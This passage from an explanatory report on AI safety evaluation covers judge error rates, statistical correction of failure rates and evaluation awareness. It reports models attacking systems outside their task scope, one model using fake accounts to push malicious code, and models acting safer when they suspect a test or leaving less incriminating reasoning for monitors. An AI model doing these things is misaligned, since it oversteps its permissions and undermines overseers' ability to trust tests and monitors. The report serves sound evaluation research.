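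Jailbreaks make judging harder still. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 answers and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average in adversarial tests. Developers usually check a judge on a fixed set of ordinary answers, where it agrees well with people, but jailbreaks produce unusual ones. The judge may therefore mark harmless answers as harmful, which makes an attack appear to succeed, or miss a model's style of harmful answer, which makes the model appear robust.

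Some judges mostly miss failures instead. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its judge, GPT-4o mini, on 100 answers it had flagged and 100 it had not. People agreed with 99 of the flags but found 13 harmful answers among the unflagged ones. The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates, but this is true only if the judge flags a large share of all answers. At these error rates, the true harm rate is about 56% if the judge flags half of all answers. If it flags 5%, the true rate is about 17%, more than three times the observed rate. A safer model would probably have fewer harmful answers among the unflagged ones, but a tester has to check that on the model in question.

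Published error rates may also use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with experts on 270 answers and reported a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. These appear to be shares of all 270 answers. The formula for q needs false positives as a share of the safe answers and false negatives as a share of the harmful ones. Calculated that way, both rates are about 13%.

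A judge's error rates can even change between two conditions of the same experiment. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied agents that answered the same requests with and without stored memories. A human annotator checked the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 855 pairs of answers:

| | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |
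| Failure rate according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Failure rate according to the annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% |

Memories did make the agents less safe, but the judge's figures nearly doubled the size of the effect, from 11 percentage points to 20.

### Re-reading flags and correcting the rate

When failures are rare, the best way to remove false alarms is usually to have people read every flagged answer. In the example with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, they would read about 1,090 of the million answers and find 90 real failures. For the safer model, they would read about 1,009 and find nine. These counts show the tenfold difference between the models, which the judge's own rates had hidden. People also make mistakes, so each flagged answer should have two readers, with a third to settle disagreements.

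Re-reading flagged answers can't recover the failures that the judge missed. Testers can look for those in a random sample of unflagged answers, but this works poorly near the ceiling. In the example, 10 missed failures are among almost 999,000 unflagged answers. A random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them, and finding none would only put an upper limit on the misses of about 300 per million answers, three times the total number of real failures. If the judge gives a graded score, it helps to sample more heavily just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For Angell and colleagues' judge, testers would first check the answers that scored 0.5, one step below the threshold.

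Another option is to test the judge on known failures. In a study of models that cheat in evaluations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also estimated how often the monitor missed cheating that staff had identified by hand, and presented its results as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate is probably too low, because cheating that people notice is likely also easier for a monitor to detect.

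If there are too many flags to read, a tester can correct the observed rate instead. Solving the earlier formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

p̂ = (q − f) / (s − f).

The denominator is Youden's J again, this time for the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, together with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If people have labelled m₁ failures to estimate s and m₀ safe answers to estimate f, and the judge has labelled n other answers, the variance for large samples is approximately

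Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)².

Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers. It caught 90% of 200 known failures and wrongly flagged 2% of 500 safe answers. The corrected failure rate is (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 6.8%, with a 95% interval from about 5.4% to 8.3%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval from 7.5% to 8.5%, which is about a third as wide and excludes the corrected estimate.

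The correction is much less useful for rare failures. When the true rate is one in 10,000 and the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, a small relative error in f causes a large relative error in the estimated true rate. Even if the tester knew q and s exactly, people would have to label almost 500,000 safe answers to estimate the true rate with a relative error of 50%. Reading the 1,090 flagged answers would take far less work.

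The estimate can also fall below zero if the judge flags fewer answers than its false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to reviews of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. This is sensible, but the zero means only that the method couldn't detect anything. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no correction based on the judge's flags could have recovered them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate also becomes unstable when s − f is small.

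A judge's error rates can differ between models, so people should label answers from each model in a comparison instead of measuring the rates once and reusing them. In the memory experiment, applying the judge's error rates on answers without memories to answers with memories would give a corrected failure rate of 32%, but the annotator found 20.7%.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding work shows how much judge errors could affect the results. In 54,218 tasks, the judge flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If one task in 2,000 produced a false alarm, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, leaving 7 for Astra and 46 for Sol, a much larger relative difference. But the judge worked from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the judge caught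 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. OpenAI's monitor also has a higher severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither model received a flag at that level, and outside synthetic tests every earlier one had been a false alarm.

### What counts as a failure

A judge that follows its instructions perfectly can still produce a misleading comparison if those instructions define failure in an unusual way. Broadwater's judge put each answer into a category, so it is possible to recalculate the failure rates of Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B under different definitions. The first three rows are Broadwater's, and the last follows from the same data:

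| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.25 |
| Harmful or unrefused | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.37 |
| Harmful, unrefused or incoherent | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.49 |
| Harmful or incoherent | 5.36% | 7.36% | 0.73 |

Under the judge's instructions, an answer to a harmful request counted as "unrefused" unless it explicitly refused, even if it only suggested a safe alternative. About 14% of Gemma's answers and fewer than 0.5% of GPT-OSS's fell into this category. GPT-OSS gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time, while Gemma never did.

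Gemma looks worse under all three of Broadwater's definitions but safer under the fourth. The fourth would suit a company that accepts safe alternatives but not broken output. Someone who cares only about harm would use the first. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks measure only whether an answer contains forbidden content, so a safe alternative without a refusal would pass them but fail Broadwater's test. Testers should publish the rate for each category of answer so that readers can apply their own definition.

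### Models that suspect a test

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs and never fails in those runs, but fails in 1% of the others. Its measured failure rate is 4% × 1%, or 0.04%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, its real failure rate is 1%, which is 25 times as high.

Running the test a million more times would only measure the 0.04% more precisely. Importance sampling and splitting don't help either, because they estimate how the model answers a given prompt, and the prompt still contains whatever cues led the model to respond as if it were being tested. A forecast based on extreme value theory fails for the same reason. All these methods assume that the model would give the same distribution of answers in deployment, and test results alone can't confirm that.

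The figure of 96% comes from one of AISI's tests of models before their release, which it described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. If 10,000 such runs produced no failures, only about 400 would show how the model behaves without that thought, and the upper limit for its failure rate in that state would be 0.75% instead of 0.03%. Even those 400 runs are uncertain evidence, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

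A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour in its audit of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made those choices safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the score.

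Changes in behaviour under test could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes models that present themselves as safer when they detect a test. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked systems outside the scope of its task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't yet tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as fake, the test overstates the danger. However, AISI notes that other models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

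Evaluators can draw different conclusions from the same results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card on 9 September 2026 to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In one test, models faced a nearly impossible hacking task and could often make progress only by attacking a system outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result covers only two planted services in unusually hard exercises. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra for deception,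 found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Developers can make tests more realistic and check whether suspicion changes the results. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This is reassuring, although it covers only suspicion that the models wrote down. A stronger check would vary how much reason a model has to suspect a test, keep the task otherwise unchanged, and compare the model's behaviour.

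### What to state with a near-perfect score

Anyone who publishes a near-perfect safety score should give readers the following:

1. The raw counts for each category: prompts, answers per prompt, flagged answers, and failures that people confirmed.
2. The source of the prompts, including how many are translations or variants of each other, and whether the testers chose them because particular models had failed on them.
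3. The exact model version, temperature, system prompt and tools, the number of attempts allowed, and whether content filters were active.
4. The definition of a failure, with separate counts for harmful, unrefused and incoherent answers and for each level of severity.
5. The judge's name, version and instructions, and its misses and false alarms on this model's answers, along with how many answers people read and how they chose them.
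6. A confidence interval that allows for related prompts and the judge's errors. If there were no failures, an upper limit on the failure rate.
7. The number of prompts that produced failures, and the failure rate on the worst of them.
8. The refusal rate on harmless prompts.
9. For any estimate too small to check by ordinary sampling, the method, the lowest probability at which someone has checked it against direct counts, and whether a second method agreed.
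10. The users and requests that the score should represent, and the expected number of failures at that volume.
11. How often the model mentioned a possible test, and the failure rates with and without those runs.
12. For a comparison, the results of both models on the same version of the test, with the same judge and settings.
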